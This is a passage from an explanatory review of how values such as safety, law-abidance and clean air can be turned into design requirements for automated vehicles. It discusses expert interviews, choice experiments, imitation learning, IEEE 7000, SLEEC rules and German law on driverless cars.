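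Later work has moved towards ordinary driving. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing whether cars drive with common sense. For *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to judge minor incidents. In one story, a parent driving a child to school meets a yellow light. Versions of the story differ in whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether the parent stops or speeds up, and whether the trip ends safely or with a minor collision. About half of the ethicists read the stories, the rest watched them as animated clips, and all rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

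The ethicists who watched the clips rated drivers who obeyed the rules above those who broke them (4.94 to 3.28), while those who read the stories rated the rule-breakers higher (5.17 to 3.79). A collision lowered the rating by about two points in the stories but made no clear difference in the clips. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the violation, but their design can't confirm this. A manufacturer that wanted public support for bending traffic rules could therefore get it by using written stories instead of clips.

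The driver's character had the largest effect overall, at 2.39 points. This is a problem for designers because a car can't have a human character, such as that of a caring parent, but the researchers suggest that driving style could play a similar role. They also report that ethicists who favoured different moral theories tended to agree, and take this as a sign that software could follow shared judgements. However, the ethicists were sorted by theory using a questionnaire whose underlying model fitted their answers poorly, which weakens this evidence.

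### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Interviews can bring out reasons that survey designers didn't think to list. Suryana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, invited 35 experts on automated vehicles to be interviewed, and 18 agreed. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. They included specialists in motion planning, safety, psychology, ethics and law, but no regulators and nobody whose listed expertise was environmental.

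The experts first answered open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. The researchers split the answers into single statements and separated each recommended behaviour, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for it. The reasons fell into 13 categories. Ten would apply to almost any automated vehicle: safety, compliance with the law, social legitimacy, fairness, efficiency, comfort, interaction with other people, adaptation to local norms, public acceptance and environmental responsibility. The other three were continuous monitoring of the road, proper warning before a human takes over, and not relying on a driver to stay alert.

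People who agreed on a category could still disagree about what it required. Several experts treated obeying traffic law as a moral baseline. One American safety consultant thought that cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers do not, but should exceed the speed limit if the surrounding traffic made that safer. Another expert noted that a car that had to avoid all risk would never move.

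The researchers then showed the experts a video of the car behind the cyclist at the double yellow line and asked what would happen next. Five expected the person in the car to take control and pass the cyclist. One said waiting behind a cyclist beside an empty lane would look "stupid" to human drivers, and a British expert thought passing would be legal if the cyclist was riding at less than 10 miles per hour.

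Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. The paper cites six who favoured overtaking, while only the specialist in law said that the car should stay behind. The researchers had asked for predictions, so only some experts offered these opinions, and the six-to-one split doesn't show what the whole group thought.

The experts treated safety as the first and non-negotiable priority, but they used it to argue for opposite actions. One wanted the car to wait because overtaking is risky, and another wanted it to overtake because a slow car disrupts traffic and creates risk behind it. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should always put safety first, obey the law by default, and depart from it for comfort, efficiency or the environment only if safety is fully maintained. Taken literally, that condition would forbid nearly all overtaking, because driving in the oncoming lane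 always adds some risk. A designer using the rule would have to decide how much added risk still counts as safe, and the interviews don't provide a number.

Only one expert, the American consultant who would let cars exceed the speed limit, gave environmental responsibility as a reason. The consultant wanted smoother traffic to save fuel and cut emissions, and mentioned emissions again in the cyclist case. A British consultant said that cars have a duty to avoid harming animals, but the researchers classified this reason as fairness.

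That only one of the 18 experts mentioned the environment is weak evidence that experts hardly care about it. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share of experts who would raise the subject could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%, and the researchers in fact recruited them through their own contacts and referrals. The first question also asked for a single example about planning a manoeuvre, which brings crashes to mind sooner than exhaust fumes. Someone who cares a great deal about emissions may think that they should be reduced through the choice of route or engine. Four other categories also rested on one expert each, including public acceptance, which manufacturers still have to consider.

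The count does show that a vehicle safety specialist can, unprompted, see emissions as a reason for a particular manoeuvre, though most of these specialists did not mention them. A company that consulted a similar group and built only what most of its members asked for would probably leave emissions out. The later interview questions, which the paper doesn't analyse, could not have corrected this because they asked the experts to rank the wishes of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, and included no one to represent the people who breathe the exhaust.

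### Asking about safety, time and emissions together

To learn how much delay people would accept for cleaner air or a safer street, researchers have to ask about delay, air quality and safety in the same question. Transport economists do this with choice experiments, which show each respondent a series of paired options, such as two driving styles for the same commute, that differ in several respects at once. Researchers can also analyze these choices with conjoint analysis, the method behind the Moral Machine, but the differences between the options here are small and ordinary.

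A questionnaire might describe each driving style by its travel time, carbon dioxide emissions and the number of deaths it would cause per 100 million trips. The researchers assume that each feature adds to or subtracts from a style's score, and that people tend to choose the style with the higher score. They then look for the weights that best explain the answers. In an invented example, the weights could be −0.10 for each minute, −0.04 for each death per 100 million trips and −0.0005 for each gram of carbon dioxide.

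The ratios between the weights show how much of one thing people would give up for another. A minute counts as much as 200 grams of carbon dioxide. One death per 100 million trips counts as much as 0.4 minutes on every trip, so these respondents would give up 40 million minutes, or about 76 years, across those trips to prevent one expected death.

Now compare two of the styles. The careful one takes two minutes longer, causes two fewer deaths per 100 million trips and emits 300 grams less. Its score relative to the faster style is

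−0.20 + 0.08 + 0.15 = +0.03

In the usual model, a score of 0.03 means that the share of people who choose the slower car is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.03)), or just under 51%. Without the emissions term, the score would be −0.12 and the share 47%. A company that never mentioned emissions could therefore truthfully report that most people preferred the faster car.

Answers to questionnaires can be unreliable because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between three and five deaths in 100 million trips, and respondents can favour clean air without giving anything up for it. The results also depend on whom the researchers ask and whose deaths the question describes, since commuters may accept a risk to cyclists that cyclists would refuse.

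### Copying human drivers

Recordings of real driving avoid some of these problems, because the drivers actually spent the time and took the risk. The simplest way to use them is imitation learning. Engineers record what was around the car at each moment and what the driver did over the next few seconds. A neural network takes each situation as input and predicts the driver's path. The training software measures how far the prediction was from the real path and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After training on millions of examples, the planner uses the network's prediction as the car's trajectory.

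One weakness is drift. If the car ends up slightly too close to the kerb, it is in a position that rarely appears in recordings of careful drivers, so its next prediction is a little worse and the errors can build up. Engineers reduce drift by adding examples of recovery from such positions to the training data.

Copied priorities are harder to notice because the network scores better in training when it copies them. If drivers on a road with a 30 mph limit average 34 mph, a network that minimises its squared error will learn to drive at 34 and would score worse at 30. If drivers pass cyclists closely, it will learn that too. In some cases the average is worse than anything the drivers did. If half of them stay behind a cyclist and half swing out by 2.5 metres, the average path swings out by 1.25 metres and may hit the bicycle. Many newer planners avoid this averaging mistake by predicting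 several paths, each with a probability.

Engineers can cap the speed at the legal limit and delete every pass closer than, say, 1.5 metres from the training data. Both steps put an explicit value back into the system, because somebody has to choose the numbers. Deleting data can also leave the network with few examples of how to behave on narrow roads, if most of the close passes happened there.

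Inverse reinforcement learning estimates drivers' priorities from recordings of their driving, so that a planner can apply them on roads that nobody recorded. Engineers first list the features that might matter, such as time, comfort and distance from others. They assume that drivers usually choose the path that scores best on some weighted sum of these features. The software starts with a guess at the weights, predicts which paths drivers with those weights would choose, and compares the predictions with the recordings. If real drivers kept more distance from others than predicted, it raises the weight on that feature. It repeats this process until the predictions match the recordings on average.

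In a simple case, the weights can be found by hand. Suppose drivers can pass a cyclist at once, or wait for a gap in traffic and leave an extra metre. When waiting costs 4 seconds, 73% of them wait, and when it costs 8 seconds, 27% do. Let a be the weight on a metre of room and b the weight on a second. The usual model of choice turns these percentages into two equations:

a − 4b = 1

a − 8b = −1

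The solution is b = 0.5 and a = 3. A metre of room for the cyclist is therefore worth six seconds to these drivers.

That figure reflects only the preferences of the drivers, who save the time. The cyclists had no say in it, although they bear the risk, and they might think that a metre was worth a minute. Inverse reinforcement learning also reproduces speeding, because it assumes that people who regularly exceed the limit gain something by it and gives that gain a weight. Even if the engineers put emissions on the list, their weight is unreliable too, because it is inferred from the driving of people who could not see how much carbon dioxide they were emitting and may have driven gently only for comfort.

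However, inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage over plain imitation, because engineers can read the weights and change them. They could have a car learn to merge smoothly from human drivers, then raise the weight on leaving cyclists room to a level that cyclists would accept. They would still need to test how the car behaves with the new weight.

### Settings chosen by the passenger

Some designers would rather not pick one set of values for everybody. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let a car's user choose how the car weighs lives in an unavoidable crash. Its settings would range from favouring other people, through treating everyone alike, to favouring the passengers. The user would bear some of the responsibility for this moral choice.

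Cars on the road already have milder versions. Many let the driver choose a sporty or economical mode, or the distance that cruise control keeps from the vehicle ahead. Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human has to supervise, has offered driving profiles that differ in assertiveness. In 2022 the company recalled about 54,000 cars because the software could let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In 2025 it brought back a profile called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes. A shorter following distance or a rolling stop changes the risk to people outside the car, even though none of these settings involves choosing whose life matters more.

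*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* lets the passenger speak instead of choosing from a menu. The passenger says something like "I'm feeling dizzy", and a language model assigns a whole number to each of six penalties: for missing the target speed, accelerating or braking hard, steering quickly, steering sharply, leaving the centre of the lane, and risking a collision. The model's instructions allow numbers from 0 to 10, but the paper's description starts at 1. This matters because a zero for collision risk would remove that adjustable penalty. None of the six penalties covers energy or emissions, so a passenger who asked for a greener ride could get one only indirectly.

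The software divides each number by the average of all six, so only their proportions matter. When a passenger asked the car to drive normally, the penalties for hard braking and collision risk were both 5. For the dizzy passenger, the penalty for hard braking was 7 and the one for collision risk was still 5. Collision risk therefore counted for almost 30% less relative to hard braking, although the passenger had said nothing about safety. The penalty for missing the target speed also fell, which may have made up for this. A passenger who has to approve the change hears only that the ride will be smoother.

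In a simulated merge into traffic, three different requests to hurry each led to a merge in 10.0 seconds, compared with 10.4 for "Be conservative". The difference was small because the surrounding cars limited how quickly the car could merge. In a second test, on a slip road, the car hit another vehicle. The researchers had given the model a description which said that the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision, and the software applied the resulting weights before the car had merged. Those weights differed from the set for normal driving only in the penalty for hard acceleration and braking, which was 3 instead of 5. The planner also has a large fixed penalty for paths with a collision probability above 5%, which no request can change, but it didn't prevent the crash. A better language model might not have helped, because the description it received was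 wrong. The researchers' solution, switching descriptions at the right moment, worked in the same scene, but it requires the car to detect which stage of the manoeuvre it has reached.

Only the passenger confirms a change, although nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians share its risks. The best argument for allowing this is that people have different needs, and human drivers already choose how fast and how close to drive. But a human driver who endangers others can lose their licence, while a passenger who asks the car to hurry may never learn what it did in response. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal ethics settings would also be self-defeating. In their argument, each person has a reason to choose the selfish setting, but the roads become more dangerous for everyone if they all choose it, so they would be better off under one mandatory setting.

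That argument is strongest for settings that move risk from the passenger to others. It doesn't justify stopping passengers from choosing a slower or cleaner ride, or one that leaves cyclists more room. A reasonable rule would let passengers lower the risk to other people but not raise it above a public limit. The limit would have to apply to the risk of each trajectory rather than to the weights because, as the dizzy passenger's request shows, changing one weight can change how much another counts.

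Emergencies are the hardest case for such a rule. Someone taking a badly injured person to hospital has a good reason to hurry, and most people would forgive them for it. But a car can't easily tell whether a passenger has an emergency or is just running late, and passengers would soon learn to claim emergencies falsely. The law lets ambulance drivers break some traffic rules under certain conditions. If automated cars are to have a similar exception, legislators should define it, and the car should be able to check that it applies.

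## Turning stakeholders' values into requirements

In 2016 NHTSA asked companies developing automated vehicles to voluntarily explain how they dealt with conflicts between values. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that they had no engineering method for doing this, and the agency dropped the request a year later. Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) recount the episode in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* and propose a method, one of several that now exist.

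These methods are needed because an engineer can't work out what to build from a value such as safety or clean air alone. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (Umbrello and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies Van de Poel's values hierarchy to automated vehicles. In this hierarchy, each value leads to norms, which are general rules of conduct, and each norm leads to design requirements. In an example from the Daimler and Benz Foundation's *Value-based decision-making* that fits this pattern, a ball rolls into the road from behind parked cars. The value is safety, the norm is to expect a child to run after the ball, and the requirement could be a lower top speed or a minimum distance from the spot hidden from the car's sensors.

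### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design for information technology. It consists of three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the product takes shape. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom the product will affect, directly or indirectly, what those people value, and where the values conflict. In empirical investigations, they use methods such as interviews and surveys to check their conclusions and learn what trade-offs people would accept. In technical investigations, they examine which features support or undermine each value and look for designs that reduce the conflicts.

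In *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020) applied the approach to autoELF, a driverless family car from a research project of eight German universities. A parent who drives also makes sure that children get in and out safely and notices if someone falls ill. The team had to decide how a car without a parent in it would do these things.

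One planned function was health monitoring. Sensors that detect a medical emergency protect passengers' welfare but may also invade their privacy, a conflict that designers can foresee in a conceptual investigation. Interviews would then show whether passengers worry about their privacy, and how much. If passengers differ, one technical solution is to leave monitoring off until each new user agrees to it.

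Finally, the designers put their decision into formal language. In the paper's example, they decide not to store health data, and this becomes "the system shall delete health data of passengers after their ride is completed". An engineer can implement this requirement, but it is weaker than the decision because it lets the car store the data during the ride. It also sets no deadline for deletion, so a tester couldn't say when the car had failed.

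The team listed ten stakeholder groups, including other road users and environmental associations. Their table of values covers only the five they considered most important: passengers, other family members, developers, maintainers and remote control room operators. All five value sustainability. But when the team assessed seven functions of the car as examples, they mentioned sustainability for only one, help with loading wheelchairs and luggage, and listed sustainability as a benefit there. Another function lets every family member order the car. This could easily lead to more trips, some with nobody on board, yet the team listed only safety and efficiency as values the function might harm.

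Graubohm and colleagues excluded most outside groups because those groups matter mainly for the driving itself, which their study did not cover. They relied on the design team alone and planned to interview stakeholders later. Their results therefore show what engineers can foresee by themselves, which was a good deal about privacy and little about pollution.

Millar and colleagues turned value sensitive design into a four-hour workshop and tried it with 16 people from the vehicle industry. The participants had to decide what a car should do when it is 100 feet from a crosswalk and there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian will step out. They listed stakeholders, named the goals and values of a few, and described where these conflicted. Then they tried to resolve a conflict in one of three ways. They could dissolve it, for example with a footbridge that would let both the pedestrian and the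 passenger keep moving, find a compromise that would satisfy each value in part, or make a trade-off that would sacrifice one of the values.

The participants named far more stakeholders than they had before the workshop, and several said they would use the method at work. But the study didn't test whether they went on to design better vehicles.

### The IEEE standard

Value sensitive design lets teams choose their own tools and order of work, which makes it hard for a company to repeat or audit. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, approved a more structured process, IEEE 7000, in June 2021. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted this voluntary standard the following year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

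ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) divides the work into five processes. In four of them, the organisation describes how and where the system will operate, elicits and ranks the values at stake, defines ethical requirements, and designs the system to reduce the risk of not meeting them. The fifth, managing transparency, accompanies the others.

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how to identify the relevant values in practice. Spiekermann and Winkler both helped write the standard, so they are advocating it as well as explaining it. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders imagine the system in wide use. They ask which values it would help or harm, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which principles it involves that the team holds and would want society to keep. Students who answered such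 questions for a Viennese telemedicine company found 54 ways its product could harm values and 63 ways it could promote them.

The team then groups the answers around core values. In one example, a clothing shop wants to track the location of its elderly customers indoors. The core value is helpfulness. Quick access to staff is one of its "value qualities", the forms the value takes in this setting. Each pair of core value and value quality leads to an ethical value requirement, preferably with a testable threshold. The team identifies threats that could prevent the system from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each one. Some requirements concern the organisation instead of the software, because a help button is useless if the shop employs too few people to answer it. The same would be true of a help button in a driverless taxi if the service had too few remote operators.

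The main output is a Value Register, a numbered record that links each core value to its qualities, requirements, threats and controls. An engineer who wants to relax a threshold can look up why it was set. When vital interests such as health are at stake, the team also estimates the likelihood and damage of each threat and documents the remaining risk.

Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. One group of students read such a list before analysing the shop's system and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to elderly customers, who cared most about getting help. A vehicle company could likewise learn things from people at a bus stop or school gate that published lists of principles leave out.

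The standard leaves the hardest technical choices to its users. According to its abstract, it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). Each organisation also sets its own thresholds, so it could follow every process and still set a poor one. The process is also demanding. The chief technology officer of a UNICEF platform that tried it estimated that it changed 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again.

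### Looking for conflicts

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) looks for values where they clash. Its model, from earlier work by Damm and colleagues, describes each road user by its available actions, its goals in order of priority, and its beliefs, which may be wrong. A road user faces a conflict if, given its beliefs, no strategy meets its goals better than all the others. Suppose two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, each with the goal of getting through without a collision. Going is better if the other car waits, and waiting is better if the other car goes, so neither option is best in every case.

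A car can wrongly infer a conflict, for example when the other driver has already decided to wait. It can also miss a real one, as when it passes a cyclist closely and doesn't detect that the cyclist was frightened.

To represent values, Rakow and colleagues add an imaginary agent whose goals are the car's moral and social obligations. A value conflict is then a conflict between the car and this agent. The agent cannot stop the car, so the car can always ignore it. Rakow and colleagues do not specify how often a car may ignore the agent before the car no longer counts as upholding the value.

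Developers can use the model to find out what cyclists want in five steps:

1. They make rough, cautious assumptions about what people value.
2. They build a simplified model of how cars and cyclists meet, including the goals, beliefs and actions of each.
3. They use simulation, or software that systematically explores the situations the model allows, to find conflicts. If they initially give cyclists' comfort little weight in the model, more conflicts will appear.
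4. They show these scenes to cyclists, varying details such as the light and the road surface.
5. They correct the model and their assumptions, then search again until the results match what cyclists expect.

Cyclists who watch such scenes might say they mind spray, noise or a blocked view as well as a lack of space. A car that always left them 1.5 metres of space could still splash them. Rakow and colleagues give this as an illustration and don't report a trial with real cyclists.

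Developers will still miss some conflicts, so they should also have the car record what happens on the road and give people a way to report bad experiences. If a cyclist complains about how a car passed them and the log contains only distance and speed, engineers may not be able to tell what went wrong. They can then start recording whether the road was wet. This process misses people who don't complain, and a cyclist may not know which company's car passed them.

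Once developers understand a conflict, they may be able to remove it by changing the car's beliefs, actions or goals. They could give the car sensors that detect signs of a cyclist's discomfort, forbid close passes, or make travel time less important than leaving cyclists room. Forbidding close passes is probably the easiest to test, since it doesn't depend on detecting discomfort.

### "More than half the distance"

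Since nobody has defined exactly what upholding a value means, Rakow and colleagues suggest approximating it with rules about how often one value should take priority over another. In their example, environmental concerns must take priority over driving efficiency for more than half of the total distance travelled.

This rule is more specific than a promise to care about the environment. It specifies the two values, their order of priority, and a minimum share in a unit that every car already measures. An auditor with the right logs could determine that a car had failed because it reached only 45%.

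But the rule doesn't define what giving priority means. It could mean slowing down slightly to save a gram of fuel per kilometre, or taking a long detour to avoid a nature reserve. The rule also doesn't specify whether the total applies to a trip, a year or a whole fleet, or whether "environmental concerns" include noise and local air pollution as well as carbon dioxide. If efficiency includes fuel efficiency, the same choice will often serve both values, and it is unclear whether kilometres driven that way count towards the total.

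The rule also treats all kilometres alike. If a 10-kilometre trip passes a school for 300 metres, that stretch is only 3% of the distance. The car could therefore meet the target on an empty main road, where doing so makes little difference to the passenger, without reducing the pollution children breathe at the school. A better rule would measure grams of pollution or the number of people exposed, or would specify the places where the environment must come first.

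### Setting the limits of a car's discretion

Rakow and colleagues also propose value-aligned operational design domains. Besides the usual driving conditions, these specify which goals the car may sacrifice for which others, and when it must leave the decision to someone else. Each domain has conditions for entering, staying in and leaving it, all with a required level of confidence.

In their example, a car on a highway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic as it judges best. It can enter this domain if it doesn't plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds. To stay in it, the car must be in normal traffic, on its way to its destination and not planning to exit within 30 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the delay will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave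 the highway within 30 seconds, it hands control to the driver. In other domains, a remote operator could take over instead.

The three goals are formally equal, but only travel time has a limit, so emissions could double without the car having to prompt anyone. Designers could correct this with a matching exit condition, such as a 10% rise in emissions over the cleanest practical way of making the trip. A design can thus favour one value even when its designers have deliberately left the values unranked.

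### Rules that software can check

SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are a more precise way to write requirements. Each has the form "when this happens, then do that", and can include a time limit after the word "within" and exceptions after "unless". According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), such rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions and don't set its overall objectives. They are therefore better suited to expressing constraints than targets.

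The strict form lets software search for contradictions. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) model stakeholders' values as goals and automatically translate the goals into SLEEC rules. They then check the rules with a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC, which detects two kinds of conflict. In a vacuous conflict, triggering one rule always leads to breaking another. In a situational conflict, two rules are usually compatible but conflict in some circumstances. Because each rule comes from a goal, engineers can trace a contradiction back to the values behind it.

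The case study was a medical sensor network that monitors patients' vital signs, not a vehicle. The software found a conflict when a patient switched from full to partial monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors. One rule required the tracking to be under way within 300 seconds of its start, and another forbade it once the patient's new consent took effect.

Two requirements specialists and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The three agreed to anonymise the data, change how the system transmits them, and remove the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking. A patient who had asked for less monitoring would still be monitored outdoors, though anonymously. No patient took part in the negotiation, although the solution may be sensible. Software can also find a contradiction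 between punctuality and clean air, and a taxi company could settle it in the same way, without consulting the people affected by the pollution.

### Clean air at a school gate

*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) classifies emissions in the Delft interviews as a moral reason and as a matter of strategy, but never places them at the level of single manoeuvres or vehicle control. The following example uses invented figures to show how the value of clean air could apply at that level.

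A company runs automated petrol taxis that take children to a primary school. A parent complains that exhaust collects at the gate while the taxis wait for it to open. The passengers and the company are direct stakeholders, while pupils who walk, teachers and neighbours are indirect ones. Young children can't judge their own exposure, so parents or a school nurse would have to speak for them.

The core value is children's health, and the value quality is clean air at the gate while pupils are there. A reasonable norm is that cars shouldn't run their engines near pupils if they can avoid it. To make this testable, somebody has to define "near" and decide when pupils are likely to be there. The company and the school settle on 150 metres from the gate, from 8 to 9 in the morning on school days. In the style of a SLEEC rule, the requirement is:

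**when** the car stops **and** it is within 150 metres of the gate **and** it is between 8 and 9 on a school day, **then** switch off the engine **within** 5 seconds

If 60 taxis each used to idle for four minutes every morning, they produced 240 engine-minutes of exhaust. The rule cuts this to 5 engine-minutes. If someone later proposed a limit of 60 seconds to spare the starter motors, the total would rise to 60, and the Value Register would show that the existing limit was set to protect children's health.

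The next task is to look for threats. Suppose another rule requires the cabin to stay above 16°C while a passenger is on board, but the heating works only when the engine is running. On a cold morning, the two rules conflict. The company could add "unless the cabin is below 16°C and someone is inside", but on the coldest days that exception might apply to nearly every taxi and bring the total back towards 240. Warming the cabin before the taxi arrives would be better, so that it stays warm enough for four minutes. In Millar and colleagues' terms, this dissolves the conflict.

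A taxi could also drive around the block until the gate opened, and the engine-off rule would not apply because the taxi never stopped. The company therefore needs a second requirement that limits total engine time in the zone, whether or not the cars are moving. Driving 300 metres through the zone at 20 mph takes about 34 seconds, so the 60 taxis need about 34 engine-minutes in total, and stopping adds 5. A limit of 45 engine-minutes for the whole fleet would leave room for about eleven extra passes. The engine-off rule should also apply wherever else the taxis wait, or they may move the exhaust to another street.

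The 150-metre boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since the air is hardly different at 151 metres. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. A taxi's duty to switch off could then weaken gradually with distance. A gradual rule seems fairer, but a sharp boundary is easier for a tester to check and for a parent to understand.

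To test the first requirement, engineers can make a taxi stop 200 times in a mock school zone and check in the log that the engine was off within 5 seconds each time. The result could be used as evidence in an assurance case, but it wouldn't prove that the children's air was cleaner. The two requirements together cut the fleet's engine time in the zone by about 86%. If the taxis had caused 10% of the pollution at the gate, and their pollution fell in proportion to engine time, total pollution there would fall by less than 9%. Changes in the weather could hide a drop that small for weeks, so the school would need to measure pollution for a long time before and after the change. It might find that delivery vans were a bigger problem than the taxis.

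### Whether these methods rank values

Critics often object that such methods produce long lists of values and leave engineers to choose among them. Participants in Millar and colleagues' workshop gave this some support when they complained that they had no logical way to decide which stakeholders to consider first. Graubohm and colleagues predicted that passengers would put safety before the look and feel of the car, but hardly anyone would disagree with that.

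The objection applies less to the IEEE standard, which requires executives and stakeholder representatives to rank the core values. Spiekermann and Winkler list seven criteria for the ranking. For example, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, leaders should be able to accept responsibility for the priorities, and "the environment is maximally preserved". The organisation must also consider existing ethical guidelines. In the clothing shop, such guidelines could move privacy back above helpfulness, even if customers cared more about getting help.

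However, the seven criteria can conflict, and the list doesn't include a rule for which should prevail. One criterion is whether the organisation can commit to the priorities in its business mission, which for a taxi company may favour punctuality over clean air. Ranking the values also doesn't determine how much of one to give up for another. If clean air always came above punctuality, the taxis could never drive to the school.

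Spiekermann and Winkler say that the standard doesn't treat core values as trade-offs. But in the school example, the figures of 5 seconds, 16°C and 45 engine-minutes set a trade-off, because they determine how much convenience and comfort passengers give up for the children at the gate. The values are ranked, contrary to the objection, but the objection is right that a ranking leaves much of the decision open. A company could reduce the problem by recording beside each number who gains from it, who loses and who agreed to it.

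Silva Junior and colleagues would make some values non-negotiable. They distinguish "hard ethics", such as safety and certification, which a system must never violate, from "soft ethics", such as privacy, autonomy and fairness, which allow controlled trade-offs. They give no environmental example of either. The parents at the school gate could reasonably argue that exhaust is a safety issue, while the taxi company would probably prefer to treat it as negotiable.

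## Rules that put human life first

Legislators and ethics committees have also tried to make human life a non-negotiable value. The strongest way to do this is strict priority, also called lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where every word that begins with A comes before any word that begins with B, whatever letters follow. A planner that gives life strict priority compares trajectories by their risk to life and uses time, comfort or emissions only to break a tie.

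The main attraction of giving human life strict priority is that small benefits, however many, can never outweigh a death. With the weights from the invented commuting questionnaire, saving a minute for each of 50 million passengers would outweigh one death. Strict priority also means that a manufacturer has no weight it can adjust to trade life for punctuality.

### The German ethics code

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) adopted a limited version of this idea. The transport minister appointed its 14 members. They included a former constitutional judge, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a bishop, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation, but nobody from an environmental organisation.

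The seventh of the code's 20 rules covers dangerous situations that remain unavoidable despite every technical precaution. Protecting human life then has top priority, and the software must allow damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission ranked animals between people and property but gave the environment no rank. If a car can rule out injuring people, it should protect highly developed animals before it avoids simple, calculable damage to property.

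The ninth rule forbids software to choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, which excludes the preference for the young that Moral Machine users expressed. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission explained the difference by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who those few will be. Programming that minimises the number of victims is defensible on the same grounds if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. This condition is hard to meet because a pedestrian and a passenger rarely gain equally from the same change. The members rejected sacrificing one person to save several others but could not agree on what a car should do if several people are already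 in imminent danger.

They also had doubts about ranking life above property. Damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and other damage could cut off a city's electricity, so a car that protects people by hitting property may end up hurting more of them. To avoid this, the car would have to forecast the consequences of each collision, which no system could do reliably. The commission kept the simple rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

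Outside emergencies, the code leaves more room for trade-offs. It permits unavoidable risks as long as automated driving causes less harm than human driving. On whether drivers may overrule a safer machine, the commission wrote that no ethical rule "always places safety before freedom".

### From code to statute

In 2021 Germany turned part of the code into law. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must account for the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight the lives by personal characteristics.

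The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), attributes the priority of life to the commission's seventh rule. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) notes that the bill became law almost unchanged. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, describes the 2021 sections as the law that still governed driverless vehicles in May 2026.

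The code puts all personal injury above property damage, while the statute gives explicit priority only to human life and leaves other interests to be ranked by their "importance". Clean water or a protected habitat could count as a legally protected interest, since the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. But section 1e doesn't indicate where a programmer should rank them. Section 1f explicitly mentions the environment, making the vehicle's keeper responsible for the vehicle's environmental compatibility. The German federal government expected autonomous driving to reduce emissions and land use, but none of the requirements for the driving software would ensure these reductions.

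The statute also leaves open what counts as a personal characteristic. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) ask whether a car may treat someone crossing illegally differently from someone obeying the law. It is also unclear whether a car may take into account the number of people at risk. The law does not explicitly prohibit this, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the commission, think lawmakers probably meant to forbid it, because the constitutional court has ruled against sacrificing innocent people to save others. Kirchmair argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to minimise harm, potentially even by weighing some lives against others, and criticises the German law for not fully regulating such dilemmas.

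For the car behind the cyclist, the duty to obey traffic law matters more than any of this. On a German road with a solid line, a driverless car would have to stay behind the cyclist, because it can lawfully continue at the cyclist's speed. If a broken-down lorry blocked the lane, the car would have to stop, propose a way round and let a human supervisor decide. The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, but the car must refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone.

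### European, British and UN rules

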